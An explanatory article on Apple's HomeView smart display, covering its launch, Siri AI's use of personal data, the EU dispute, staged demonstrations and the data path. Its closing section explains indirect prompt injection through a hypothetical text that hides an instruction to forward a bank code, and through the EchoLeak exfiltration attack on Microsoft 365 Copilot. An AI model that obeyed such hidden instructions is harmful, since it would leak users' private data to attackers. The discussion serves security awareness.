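# Apple HomeView: how its demonstrations used personal data and recognized household members by face

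## What HomeView is and what Apple announced in October 2026

Apple HomeView is a smart display with a 7-inch touchscreen, a speaker and a camera, meant for everyone in a household. Apple presented it on 13 October 2026 at an event in New York and put it on sale on 13 November for $299. Its software recognizes up to six people by face, and its voice assistant, Siri AI, can answer each person using the messages, calendar and other apps on their own iPhone. At the event Apple showed it finding a recipe in one person's text messages and the landing time of a friend's flight in another's.

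Amazon and Google have sold similar screens for years, and people use them to play music, check the weather or see who is at the door. Mistaking one family member for another does little harm when the device is reporting the weather, but a device that draws on text messages in a kitchen has to identify correctly who is standing there.

### The device

HomeView comes in two models. The tabletop model has a hinged stainless steel joint between the screen and a domed speaker base, so the screen tilts to suit the height of a counter or nightstand. The wall model has the same screen and functions, and Apple suggests it for an entryway or hallway. Each costs $299, but the wall model also needs a Schneider Home mount, which costs at least $59.95, according to Schock (2026), in *Apple HomeView ist ab heute erhältlich*. This brings the wall model's total to about $360 before installation.

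HomeView runs its own operating system and uses Apple's A18 chip, which Apple introduced in the iPhone 16 in 2024. Its camera is used for both FaceTime video calls and face recognition. The screen shows a few large items from across the room and adds detail as someone approaches. When HomeView recognizes a person, it switches from a household screen to that person's own Home Screen, with access to their Messages, FaceTime, Calendar, Reminders and Find My (Apple's app for locating people and devices). Guests can still use shared photo albums and music. Anyone can also access the weather and the thermostat, according to KSL's *Apple's HomeView brings personalized Siri to smart home* (2026), a Reuters report from the event.

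HomeView was the main product of the day. Apple also announced a new Apple TV 4K, a second HomePod mini speaker and a range of accessories it developed with LG and Schneider Electric, including a video doorbell, a thermostat and a door lock. People can control such equipment from HomeView by touch or voice.

### Siri AI, Apple Intelligence and personal context

Siri is the voice assistant Apple has shipped on its phones since 2011. Apple (2026) introduced a rebuilt version, Siri AI, on 8 June. The older Siri handled short commands and passed many harder questions to ChatGPT or another service. Siri AI answers general questions itself using information from the web, holds a conversation over several turns, takes account of what is on the user's screen, and carries out actions in apps, such as drafting an email.

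Apple Intelligence is Apple's name for the AI models and features built into its devices, and Siri AI runs on it. Some of the models run on the device, and requests too large for them go to Private Cloud Compute, a server system designed so that Apple can neither read nor keep the data. Only newer hardware supports Apple Intelligence: the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, every iPhone from the 16 onward, iPads with an M1 chip or later, and the iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip.

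Personal context is the information from a user's own messages, mail, calendar, photos and other apps that Siri AI uses to answer that user. Apple's examples include a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. Siri AI can also use information from other companies' apps, but only if their developers have connected them to Spotlight, Apple's search system.

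HomeView gets this material through each person's paired iPhone or iPad. The device must support Apple Intelligence, run the latest software and have Siri AI switched on in a supported language. Someone whose phone is too old can still ask HomeView general questions, converse with it and look for music, but cannot ask it what a friend wrote yesterday.

### Why a shared screen is harder to personalize than a phone

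A phone normally has one owner, who unlocks it and holds it at reading distance. Unlocking it establishes whose messages to search, and few other people can see the reply. A display on a kitchen counter has neither advantage, because several people pass it in a morning, two of them may speak at once, and anyone in the room can see the screen. The person who asked a question may also walk away, leaving the answer in front of a child or visitor.

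HomeView therefore has to recognize people, which covers both identification and authentication. Identification means working out which of several known people someone is, while authentication means proving that someone is who they appear to be before a system releases anything private to them.

A bank teller in a small town both identifies and authenticates her customers. She identifies a regular customer when she greets him by name as he comes through the door. A glance is enough, and if she has confused him with his brother, the result is a moment's embarrassment. When the same man asks to withdraw $2,000, she authenticates him by checking his card and having him enter his PIN, however sure she is of his face. Authentication has to work even when someone is trying to deceive her, and a mistake costs somebody money.

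Choosing whose widgets to show on HomeView is mostly a matter of identification, while opening that person's messages requires authentication. An iPhone authenticates its user with Face ID, which measures the depth of a face as well as its appearance. HomeView has no Face ID. Instead, it shows private data only when the person's own iPhone or iPad is present, so a familiar face alone should not be enough.

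### The delay

Apple had HomeView hardware ready for testing two years before it sold any. MacRumors' *Apple's Long-Delayed HomeView Was Already Being Tested in 2024* (2026) cites a filing with the Federal Communications Commission, the US agency that approves radio equipment, that records regulatory tests of the device in October 2024. The following month, Bloomberg's Mark Gurman wrote that a smart home "command center" from Apple could arrive as soon as 2025, according to MacRumors' *Apple Home*.

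Apple previewed a more personal Siri at its developers' conference in June 2024, but in March 2025 the company announced that it needed more time. MacRumors takes the filing as the clearest evidence yet that the late Siri held up the display. The filing establishes only the date of the tests, so the cause is an inference, but a good one. Apple built the product around personal answers, and without the new Siri, little would have set it apart from cheaper screens. The A18 chip is also consistent with a delay, since it was Apple's current phone chip when the tests took place.

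Herrera (2026) reports in *Apple’s new home devices are a bet on its upgraded Siri* that Siri AI, Apple's new assistant, relies on Gemini, Google's family of AI models. According to The Next Web, Apple licenses a custom Gemini model with roughly 1.2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) for a reported sum of around $1 billion a year, while simple tasks stay on the device. Apple's June announcement credited "Apple Foundation Models" and did not mention Google.

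Developers could test Siri AI from 8 June 2026. Apple released it to the public in English on 14 September as a beta, meaning it was usable but unfinished. Levytam (2026) notes in *Apple HomeView Smart Display Now Available for $299* that Siri AI was still in beta when HomeView went on sale two months later.

### Where Apple sells it, and in which languages it works

Apple sells HomeView in Australia, Canada, India, New Zealand, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not in the European Union. Apple says this is because Siri AI is unavailable on iPhones there, which would leave HomeView without the source of its personal answers.

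This stems from a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to open parts of their systems to competitors. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple argued that, as regulators interpret the law, launching Siri AI would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their other apps, without adequate protection. Apple had proposed an intermediary, the Trusted System Agent, to let rival assistants use the same functions safely. It also offered to launch Siri AI immediately and phase in the intermediary over 18 months. According to Apple, the European Commission accepted neither proposal.

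The Commission's spokesperson Thomas Regnier, however, called the decision "Apple's and Apple's only", according to Thesis9's *Why Can’t You Buy Apple HomeView in the EU?* (2026). He said that Apple had been unable to develop a way of working with rival assistants that met EU privacy and security standards, and had asked for an exemption instead. The negotiations were private, and outsiders cannot tell from public information whether Apple's or the Commission's account is more accurate.

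People in the EU can use Siri AI on a Mac or Vision Pro headset, but not on the iPhone or iPad that HomeView requires, so the display is unavailable there too. This is the first time the dispute has kept hardware as well as software from European customers, as AppleInsider's *Europe's clashing with Apple means no HomeView for the EU* (2026) points out. Importing a HomeView would not help, because an iPhone in the EU would still lack Siri AI. Britain is among the seven because it has left the EU and has its own competition rules.

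Language also limits the device, whose assistant went on sale in English only, with Canadian French to follow in a free update. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a release in which Apple extended Siri AI in general from English to French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish on 26 October, and promised Traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese by the end of the year.

This matters in homes where people use more than one language. Siri AI works on a phone only if the device language and the Siri language are set to the same supported language. In *Apple HomeView's Siri AI is English-only*, Peterson (2026) inferred from Apple's conditions that when Apple announced HomeView, a parent whose iPhone was set to Spanish could not bring personal context to the display. Since 26 October, that parent's phone can run Siri AI in Spanish. Apple's condition for personal requests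 mentions only "a supported language", so it is unclear whether a phone set to Spanish can supply personal context to a display that works in English.

### Why the launch mattered to Apple

Apple has sold home technology for a decade without much success. It released its Home app, which controls lights, locks and similar equipment, in 2016, and its first HomePod speaker in 2018. Amazon and Google had started earlier with cheaper hardware, and Siri gave weak answers. Apple's hardware still costs more. The Straits Times' *Apple brings AI-powered Siri home with US$299 HomeView hub* (2026), another Reuters report, lists HomeView at $299, compared with $199.99 for Amazon's Echo Show 8 and $99.99 for Google's Nest Hub.

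Apple also had financial reasons to try again. Its revenue from home products, wearables and accessories fell by 4% to about $35.7 billion in its 2025 financial year. HomeView gave Apple new hardware to sell and, more importantly in Herrera's view, another place for people to try the new Siri while the company was catching up in AI. Anshel Sag, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, thought the public was largely unaware that Siri had changed.

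Analysts disagreed about how much a better assistant would help the product. Mohit Agrawal of Counterpoint Research saw an opportunity because most smart speakers and displays in homes are cheap devices that cannot run AI models themselves, and Amazon and Google have only begun to replace them. Paolo Pescatore of PP Foresight doubted that AI alone would persuade households to buy more devices, and expected success to depend on reliability, trust and ease of use. Those conditions seem harder to meet for a product that handles private messages in a shared room, where a wrong answer can reach the wrong person.

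The launch was also an early test for John Ternus, who had succeeded Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive in September. At the iPhone event that month, Ternus described the iPhone as an "intelligent personal hub". HomeView follows that idea closely by answering personal questions from an index of the user's content that stays on the phone. Kaiann Drance, Apple's vice president of product marketing for home products, explained why its answers would be relevant: "because it's coming from your iPhone".

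The arrangement is commercially attractive to Apple because rivals cannot easily copy the years of messages and appointments already on a customer's iPhone. It also narrows the market, because a household needs a compatible iPhone or iPad to set up HomeView, and a family member with an Android phone can ask it about the weather or the news but gets no personal answers.

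## What Apple demonstrated

Apple's demonstrations of HomeView on 13 October followed a household through cooking from a recipe in a text message, waiting for a friend's early flight, and getting the family off to school and work. Stephen Nellis of Reuters described them most fully, in the report that KSL carried, but he gave each scene only a sentence or two and left several steps unexplained.

Apple seems to have invited reporters to a demonstration space in New York without giving the kind of public keynote it streams for a new iPhone. That may be why Reuters reported an event in New York, while MacRumors' *Welcome Home* (2026) said Apple "didn't hold an event" that day. AppleInsider's *Apple HomeView hands on* (2026) called the occasion Apple's "NYC experience".

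### The recipe

HomeView recognized a user's face, and Siri AI fetched recipes from that person's text messages, found a nearby farmer's market for the missing ingredients, and updated shopping lists. Nellis did not report what the user said, so the user may have made one request or asked for each step separately. A single request would be the harder test, because Siri AI would have to plan the steps itself and the user could not correct one result before the next step began.

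The scene combines personal context, information from outside the phone and an action in an app. Apple (2026) gave a similar but easier example when it introduced Siri AI in June. A user receives a text about a potluck with friends, discusses with Siri what to bring, and adds a recipe to the Notes app. The text is already on the user's screen, whereas Siri AI had to find the right message in the HomeView scene. A message containing a recipe may be months old and may not include the word "recipe".

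Nellis did not explain how Siri AI knew which ingredients were missing. A phone has no record of what is in the fridge unless somebody has made one. If the user named the missing items aloud, Siri AI only had to follow the conversation. It could also have compared the recipe with a list on the phone, which would work only if the household kept the list accurate. Or it may have treated every ingredient as missing, which could lead the family to buy ingredients they already had.

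Siri AI probably chose the farmer's market because such markets generally sell fresh ingredients, without knowing whether this one had the items on the list. A map service can give a market's location and perhaps its opening hours, but it rarely lists what the stalls have that day.

HomeView also has a simpler recipe function. TWiT's *Everything You Need To Know About Apple's Smart Home* (2026), an AI-generated and human-reviewed summary of a podcast discussion by Jennifer Pattison Tuohy of The Verge, who tried the device, describes sending a recipe from an iPhone to HomeView for step-by-step cooking guidance. The user has already found the recipe, so this function doesn't show how well Siri AI searches messages.

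### The friend's flight

When a different member of the household stepped in, HomeView recognized the new face and switched to that person's data. Siri AI used text messages to find when a friend's early morning flight would land and how long the friend would take to arrive. It then set a coffee maker to start a few minutes before the friend was due.

Each result in this scene depends on the one before. Suppose the friend's message gives a landing time of 6:10 and the journey from the airport takes 50 minutes. The friend would arrive at 7:00, so the coffee maker should start at about 6:55. If the plane is 40 minutes late and Siri AI relies on the message, the coffee will be ready 40 minutes too soon. Siri AI could avoid this by checking the flight's status and moving the start time, but Nellis mentioned only text messages as the source. The friend may have given the journey time in a message,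 or Siri AI may have estimated it from a map, which would leave out the wait for luggage.

The coffee maker must be one that HomeView can control, and someone must have filled it the night before. Nellis described Siri AI preparing the machine but did not report that the machine made any coffee. Apple promised "hands-free automations with voice control" in its press release, but TWiT's summary lists "upcoming local automations" with no release date, so it is unclear whether a buyer could have made the same request on the day HomeView went on sale.

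The change of user also depended on the second person's iPhone or iPad, which must be present and recently unlocked before HomeView shows Messages or Calendar, as Voorhees (2026) points out in *Apple Unveils HomeView*. An audience would not notice this requirement, and Apple could make sure it was met before a demonstration. At home, the second person's phone might be upstairs and still locked from the night before.

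### The morning rush

Apple also showed family members making competing requests as they got ready for school and work. According to an earlier Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, this scene was in a video and showed HomeView and Siri "juggling voice requests" from several people at once.

Neither Reuters report includes the requests, so it is unclear how hard the task was. Siri AI can tell one person the weather and set a timer for another without knowing who they are. If one asks about a calendar appointment and the other about a text message, it has to match each voice to the right person and keep their data separate.

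Apple's Kaiann Drance said there was "a logic built in" to manage the experience, and Apple said HomeView prioritizes people partly by who last touched it. These partial explanations don't cover what happens to one person's messages on the screen when somebody else starts speaking.

Many schoolchildren have no compatible iPhone or iPad, so in many families some of the competing requests during the school run would come from people whose personal data HomeView cannot access. This makes the task easier but the product less personal.

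### What was live, and what reporters could try

Apple showed the family scene on video, but it is less clear how it presented the recipe and flight scenes. The Straits Times version of the Reuters report, last updated at 11:24 a.m. New York time, mentions only the video. The report KSL published late that afternoon includes the recipe and flight scenes, along with interviews with two Apple executives. Nellis may have watched Apple staff perform those scenes in person between the two reports, or may have been describing more of the video. Nellis wrote that Apple "showed" Siri AI doing these things, which could mean either.

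Several reporters tried the device. Jacob Krol was optimistic about it in TechRadar's *The whole point of Apple’s HomeView isn't replacing your iPhone*, but said the hands-on time was only in Apple's demo space and too short for a full review. AppleInsider's writer liked HomeView "a lot" and left with unanswered questions. Nicole Nguyen of The Wall Street Journal thought it points toward "a more ambient future" after years of habits built around the phone, according to MacDailyNews' *Hands-on first impressions of Apple’s $299 HomeView smart display* (2026).

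Such visits are a good way to judge the screen, the sound and how quickly the display responds to a touch, but not answers that draw on personal data. To test those, a reporter would have to pair a personal iPhone with the display and ask about messages whose contents Apple had not chosen. It is unclear whether Apple let anyone do so.

Reporters could also use a phone to check part of what Apple showed. Siri AI was already in public beta a month before Apple presented HomeView, so anyone with a suitable phone could ask it about a friend's flight. But a test on a phone could not show whether a shared display would recognize the right person and fetch the answer from a phone elsewhere in the house.

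### The flight demonstration of 2024

Apple had shown a very similar flight request two years earlier. In its prerecorded keynote of 10 June 2024, Kelsey Peterson, Apple's director of machine learning and AI, asked Siri when her mother's flight would land. Siri combined details from an email with live flight tracking to give the arrival time. Peterson then asked about their lunch plans, which Siri found in a text message, and how long it would take to get from the airport to the restaurant.

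The software had to do more in the HomeView version than in Peterson's older one. It had to switch between two people and then control an appliance, whereas Peterson's request involved only her own phone and ended with information on a screen. The older version was clearer in one respect, because Peterson explained that Siri was checking live flight data.

Apple advertised the new Siri before it was ready. In a September 2024 commercial for the iPhone 16, the actor Bella Ramsey asked Siri for the name of a man from a meeting at a café a couple of months earlier, and Siri supplied it. Other parts of Apple Intelligence reached testers in the meantime. AppleInsider's *Hands on*, an early look at the iOS 18.1 test version, found Siri improving but noted that some features were still to come. When Apple postponed the personal features in March 2025, it also withdrew the commercial.

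The best-known criticism came from John Gruber, who has written about Apple on Daring Fireball for more than two decades. In his essay of 12 March 2025, *Something Is Rotten in the State of Cupertino*, he called the 2024 presentation a concept video. Gruber judged unfinished features by whether they had been demonstrated to reporters by Apple staff, tried by reporters under supervision, released to beta testers, or shipped to customers. Apple staff had not even demonstrated the personal Siri features to reporters, and Gruber blamed himself for not noticing sooner.

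By that standard, HomeView was much further along in October 2026. Reporters had touched it, and its assistant was in public beta on millions of phones.

In interviews in June 2025, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, and its marketing chief, Greg Joswiak, denied that the 2024 features had been imaginary. They said the video had shown working software that later proved too unreliable to release. According to a transcript published by Nonstrict, Federighi used that month's keynote to list what Apple Intelligence had delivered in its first year, including writing tools, email summaries and a way to clean up photos. These features were all more modest than finding a parent's flight and planning lunch around it.

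Federighi and Joswiak's account fits a March 2025 report by Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, who wrote that Robby Walker, a senior manager responsible for Siri, had told staff the features worked only between two-thirds and 80% of the time. Software that fails that often can still work perfectly in a recording, even though it is unfit to sell. Gruber's complaint about how Apple presented the features is therefore valid even if Federighi and Joswiak were right that the features existed.

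Peter Landsheft, a customer, filed a proposed class action in San Jose, California, on 19 March 2025, alleging that Apple had used false advertising to sell iPhones for features they did not have. In June 2025 a shareholder, Eric Tucker, brought a separate case in San Francisco, alleging that Apple had misled investors and had lacked a working prototype when it presented the features. Tucker's claim about the prototype contradicts what Federighi and Joswiak said that same month.

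*Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the abilities Apple described when it introduced Siri AI in June 2026 fulfilled improvements it had first promised in 2024. Nolan added that many people regarded the first version of Apple Intelligence as a misstep because it was delayed and Apple had promised too much. *WWDC 2026* (Low and Bell, 2026), Engadget's live coverage, describes a demonstration in which Apple's Mike Rockwell asked about tickets for a Suki Waterhouse concert, learned that there was a lottery, and had Siri set a reminder to enter it. Some distrust remained, and Low wondered how much of the pre-recorded stream was real.

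### What a staged demonstration can show about reliability

A successful live demonstration shows that the parts of a system can work together at least once, under conditions the company has chosen. That would have been useful evidence in 2024, when people disputed whether the features existed. A video is weaker evidence because the company can keep filming until everything works. If a feature works two-thirds of the time, the lower of Walker's figures, there is a 96% chance that at least one of three takes will succeed, assuming that one failure does not make another more likely.

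Establishing reliability takes far more trials. On the same assumption, a tester would need 29 successes in a row to be 95% confident that a feature fails less than one time in ten, because a feature that fails exactly one time in ten would produce such a run with a probability of 0.9^29, or just under 5%. A reporter cannot run that many trials in a morning at a demonstration space, particularly when several others are waiting for a turn.

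A long sequence is also less reliable than its separate steps, so a family could find the assistant unreliable even if each part of it seemed good. In the flight scene, the system must recognize the person, find the right message, establish the landing time, estimate the journey and set the coffee maker. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence works about 77% of the time. For a household that made such a request every morning, it would fail about seven times a month. At 99% per step, it would fail once or twice a month. These percentages are illustrative, since Apple has published no success rate for the scene.

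The choice of material matters as much as the number of trials. A company preparing a demonstration can use a message that clearly states the landing time. On a real phone, the friend may have sent a screenshot of a boarding pass, changed flights the next day, or mentioned another trip in the same conversation. A successful demonstration also doesn't show how the system fails. If Siri AI reports that it cannot find the flight, the user can look it up, but a confident wrong answer may leave the friend waiting at the airport.

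HomeView can also give accurate information to the wrong person. Apple showed it telling two household members apart, but two people are too few to establish how often it would confuse sisters who look alike or how it would treat a visitor.

### How Apple's executives explained the appeal

Joswiak described HomeView as "designed to be shared by everyone in the home yet feel completely personal". In AppleInsider's *Simplicity and Siri AI are the HomeView's killer features, says Apple* (2026), Apple executives called Siri AI the device's "magic" and said part of that magic was how little people should have to interact with it.

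Lilian Rincon, Apple's vice president of product marketing for AI, told Nellis that Siri AI, unlike rival assistants, does not end each exchange with a question meant to draw more information out of the user. She said this was deliberate, because Apple is "not in this game of getting you to engage".

This is an attractive idea for a kitchen display, because someone with flour on both hands wants to get the recipe without having a conversation about it. Herrera reported that the analyst Anshel Sag saw an opportunity for Apple to start again in the home, but only if Siri was "that much better".

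The condition is especially important for a product meant to require so little interaction. HomeView saves no effort if users have to open the friend's message to check the landing time, but if they don't check, they won't discover a mistake until the coffee is cold. Sometimes the best way to prevent this is for the assistant to ask a question. Only one friend was arriving in the scenes Nellis described, but if two were flying in on the same morning, Siri AI should ask which one the user means. Rincon's objection to prolonging conversations need not rule that out.

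## How Siri AI uses the data on a person's iPhone

To answer a personal question, HomeView relies on a searchable record on that person's iPhone, and it keeps no copy of anyone's messages or appointments. A language model turns the search results into an answer, and Siri AI can then carry out an action, such as adding an item to a list. Apple has documented the main parts of this system, but not exactly which steps run on the display and which run on the phone.

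### The path of a request

In the flight request from Apple's demonstration, HomeView picks up the speech and identifies the speaker. Siri AI searches that person's data for messages about the flight, and a model reads those messages and composes a reply. HomeView speaks or displays the reply, and Siri AI sets the coffee maker.

The search is the best-documented step. According to the Reuters report that KSL carried, HomeView draws on a personal search index on the user's iPhone, which must be on the same home network. HomeView stores no private data and processes encrypted user data in a walled-off part of its A18 chip. Some personal data must therefore reach HomeView, at least while it answers a request. The phone probably sends only the few passages that match the request, because sending the whole index would be slower and expose far more data, but this is an inference.

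When Apple introduced Siri AI in June, it said that software called the system orchestrator connects each request on a phone to the Spotlight index and the App Toolbox. The Spotlight index covers the user's content, and the App Toolbox is a collection of actions that apps can perform. Apple said that both work entirely on the device. The personal search index is probably the Spotlight index under another name.

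It is unclear which device converts the speech to text, which runs the model that composes the answer, and which carries out the action. The division of work may vary with the request. HomeView can control home equipment, so it could set the coffee maker itself, while the phone might handle a change to a list.

### What the index holds and how apps add to it

The index lets Siri AI search messages, emails, photos and other content on the phone. Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy* calls it a "semantic index", which is one that can be searched by meaning as well as by exact words. Such an index usually represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts that have similar meanings. A search for "soup recipe" can then find the message "soak the lentils overnight, then fry two onions", which contains neither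 word.

The model receives the user's relevant messages with each request, so it does not have to learn them in advance, and Apple says it does not train its models on users' private data. The quality of a personal answer depends heavily on the search, because the model cannot read out a recipe that the search has missed. In *WWDC26* (2026), Apple announced that it had rebuilt search in Spotlight, Photos and Mail, but gave no figure for how often the search finds the right item.

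Apps from other companies add to the index only if their developers have connected them to Spotlight. If a friend sends a recipe through a messaging app that isn't connected, Siri AI cannot find it.

Developers make actions available separately, through a system called App Intents. A developer describes an action, such as deleting a photo or starting a timer, in a standard form that Apple calls a schema. This adds the action to the tools that Siri AI's model can choose from, according to *Secure your app*, an Apple talk for developers from June 2026. Cult of Mac lists two other things for developers to provide: standard descriptions of the items in an app, and labels for what is on the screen. If a developer does only part of this work, Siri AI may be able to find a shopping list in the app but not change it.

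Siri AI can also read what is on the screen. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, expects this to spare developers some work, because a model that can interpret images doesn't need a special connection to every app. HomeView has this ability too, so a cook with a recipe on the display should be able to ask how many onions it needs without Siri searching the phone again.

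HomeView can open fewer apps than Siri AI can search. Apple does not list Mail among the personal apps on the display, but it says that Siri AI can draw on relevant information "across their apps". HomeView may therefore be able to read out a hotel confirmation number from an email but not open the email, so the user would have to check the number on the phone.

### Which models run where

Siri AI uses several models from the Apple Foundation Models (AFM) family. Apple announced the third generation in June 2026, with two models that run on devices and three on servers.

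| Model | Where it runs | Size, where Apple gives it | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | 3 billion parameters | General tasks |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable devices | 20 billion parameters, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | Expressive voices, accurate dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | On Apple's own chips in Private Cloud Compute | | Most server requests |
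| ADM 3 Cloud | On Apple's own chips in Private Cloud Compute | | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | On NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud | | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

A phone does not have enough working memory for all 20 billion parameters of AFM 3 Core Advanced, so it keeps the full model in flash storage, along with photos and apps. A small part of the model selects the sections needed for each request, and the phone loads only those. The model still requires an iPhone Air, an iPhone 17 Pro or Pro Max, or an iPad or Mac with a recent chip and at least 12 GB of memory.

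Apple has not said which model runs on HomeView, but it is most likely AFM 3 Core. HomeView has the same A18 chip as the iPhone 16, which supports Apple Intelligence but is not listed as supporting AFM 3 Core Advanced. However, Apple says HomeView will use the expressiveness settings that users choose for Siri's voice on a compatible device, and expressive voices require AFM 3 Core Advanced on Apple's other devices. The phone or a server may produce the speech for HomeView, or Apple may have found a way to run that part of the model on the A18.

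HomeView almost certainly also uses server models. Apple warns on its product page that usage limits may apply to Siri AI, and in June it said that some Apple Intelligence features have daily limits because they rely on powerful server models. The recipe request in Apple's demonstration involved a search, a map and a list, the kind of work Apple assigns to AFM 3 Cloud Pro.

In Apple's own tests, the new models did better than those they replaced. Human graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's answer on 64.7% of general text prompts and its 2025 predecessor's on 8.7%. For AFM 3 Core, the figures were 45.6% and 23.3%. AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10%. These tests compared answers to general prompts, so they don't measure how often Siri AI would find the right recipe among several years of messages.

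### How Private Cloud Compute works

When a request is too demanding for a device, the device encrypts the request so that only an approved server can read it. The server decrypts it inside a protected part of its hardware, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer. Apple's devices will trust only server software that Apple has approved with a cryptographic signature.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists five requirements for the system:

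- Stateless computation: a server uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Enforceable guarantees: the technology itself enforces the protections, so they do not depend on staff following a policy.
- No privileged runtime access: nobody has special access to a running server that would reveal users' data, not even an engineer repairing a fault.
- Non-targetability: an attacker cannot single out one person's requests without attacking the system much more widely.
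- Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and check that the servers are running it.

Text from personal messages can leave the home even though the index stays on the phone. If a server model composes the answer about a friend's flight, it needs the relevant text from the messages. In *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection*, Crosley paraphrases an Apple engineer who explained in a recorded June session that Siri AI can collect user data and send it to Private Cloud Compute only through one heavily restricted program. If a later question in the same conversation needs different data, the system has to request permission for that data too.

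Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centers. Apple then extended it to Google Cloud for the most demanding requests, using NVIDIA's graphics chips and security technology from NVIDIA, Intel and Google. To guard against tampered equipment, Apple keeps a record that it can add to but not alter, listing every Google Cloud machine in the system. For components that could leak data, technologies from at least two independent suppliers must confirm that the software is genuine.

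Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections on Google Cloud over the summer. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Apple's own servers would keep running alongside Google's and that an updated security guide was due later in the year.

### What Google supplies

Google contributed to the models as well as the data centers. Apple says it built all five models "in collaboration with Google" and used the technologies behind Gemini. It trained them on TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and rents out through its cloud service.

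Accounts differ on how closely the models are related to Gemini. Scientific American cites a Bloomberg report that the largest one derives from a specialized version of Gemini, the licensed model described earlier. MacStories describes the server models as Apple's own, trained on proprietary data and then refined with data from Google's most advanced models. Apple's phrase about using Gemini's "technologies" could fit either account.

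Apple controls the software that handles a request to HomeView, while Google supplies the building and the machines for AFM 3 Cloud Pro. The request does not go to Google's public Gemini chatbot, and Apple's executives said their arrangement differs from that service and the systems that run it.

### The recipe request, step by step

The recipe request from Apple's demonstration uses most of this system. The table presents it as a single request, and the locations are partly inferred.

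| Step | Data used | Device that holds it | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the request | The user's speech | HomeView | HomeView mishears the name of the dish |
| Identify the user | The user's face or voice | HomeView, with the iPhone nearby | HomeView takes one sister for the other |
| Find the message | The personal search index | iPhone | The search finds a different recipe |
| List the ingredients | The text of the message | iPhone, then HomeView or a server | The model leaves one out |
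| Find a market | The home's location and map data | HomeView or iPhone, and a map service | The market is closed that day |
| Update the list | The shopping list | iPhone, and probably iCloud | The items go on the wrong list, or on none |

Searching real conversations is harder than it appears from the table. Suppose an aunt sent a lentil soup recipe in March and wrote the next day, "I forgot the cumin, two teaspoons." The first message looks like a complete recipe, so the search may return it alone. The second doesn't mention soup or lentils, so the cumin's purpose is clear only when the two are read together. If she sent a photograph of a handwritten card, Siri AI would also have to read her handwriting.

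The user will notice some of these errors sooner than others. A recipe for the wrong dish is obvious as soon as it appears on the display. A missing ingredient is harder to notice because the list looks complete, so the user may discover it only while cooking, when the shops are closed.

The shopping list may fail in a similar way. If Siri AI reports that it has added cumin but puts it on an old list, the user will find out in the shop. HomeView could reduce this risk by showing the list after each change. A household trying this for the first time could catch the mistake by checking the list on the phone before anyone leaves.

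### When the iPhone is away or too old

HomeView can search a person's messages only while that person's iPhone is on the home network. It loses access when the person takes the phone to work, and may also lose it when the phone is at home but disconnected from Wi-Fi. General questions, music and household controls still work.

Families can work around some of this by sharing information. If both parents have the same family calendar on their phones, the one at home should be able to ask about Thursday's dentist appointment while the other is out. But the parent at home can't use HomeView to look up something that exists only in the absent parent's messages.

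Siri AI gives no personal answers to someone whose iPhone doesn't support Apple Intelligence, even when the phone is at home, but that person may still be able to open personal apps on the display. Apple says HomeView adapts to a recognized face so the user can reach content in Messages and Calendar, and that with an Apple Intelligence device it can "also" draw on personal context. The owner of an older iPhone might therefore be able to tap Messages and scroll to a recipe, but not ask Siri AI to find it.

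Apple's HomePod speaker already relies on a nearby iPhone or iPad. *Set up voice recognition and Personal Requests* describes how the speaker uses information from Messages, Reminders, Contacts, Calendar and Notes on a person's device. HomePod, too, requires both devices to be on the same Wi-Fi network during setup. HomeView adds a screen and an assistant that can search by meaning and combine information from several apps.

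### How conversations continue in the Siri app

A conversation that starts on HomeView can continue in the Siri app on an iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch or Vision Pro. For example, someone who asks for a recipe in the kitchen can open the app in the supermarket and ask whether dried lentils can replace tinned ones.

Apple syncs this conversation history across a person's devices through iCloud, its online storage service. The history is separate from Private Cloud Compute, whose servers do not keep requests after answering them. Even if HomeView itself keeps no private data, a record of the conversation remains in the user's account. That record may include text Siri AI quoted from a message, so deleting the message might not delete the quotation.

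Apple has described conversations moving from HomeView to other devices, but it is unclear whether someone could start one on a phone and finish it on HomeView. It is also unclear what happens to a conversation that two people take part in. If HomeView saves it to the account of whoever spoke first, one partner's questions could appear on the other's phone.

### Prompt injection

An assistant that reads messages can wrongly treat part of a message as an instruction. A language model receives the user's request and the text it has retrieved as one stream of words, and has no fully reliable way to distinguish the user's words from the rest. An attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in a message, email or web page, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

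A stranger could send a text containing a pancake recipe, followed by an instruction to forward the user's latest bank security code to another number. The text would do nothing when it arrived. If the user asked HomeView for a pancake recipe a week later, the search could find the stranger's text, and the model would read the instruction along with the recipe. If the model followed the instruction and nothing else blocked the message, the attacker would receive the code.

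In 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security showed that this could happen to a comparable product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. They named the flaw EchoLeak. A single email could carry instructions that the assistant would follow later, when the recipient asked about something else. The assistant would then leak data through an image that the software loaded automatically, so the victim did not have to click anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw before anyone was known to have used it.

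Willison (2025) had raised the same concern about Siri on 8 March 2025, just after Apple postponed the personal features. He had "a hunch" that security was part of the reason for the delay. He argued that the planned Siri was "the worst possible combination" for prompt injection because it could read private data, use tools and receive messages from strangers. Apple's executives later blamed the delay on unreliability. Even if Willison was wrong about the cause, his argument still applies to the product Apple eventually released.

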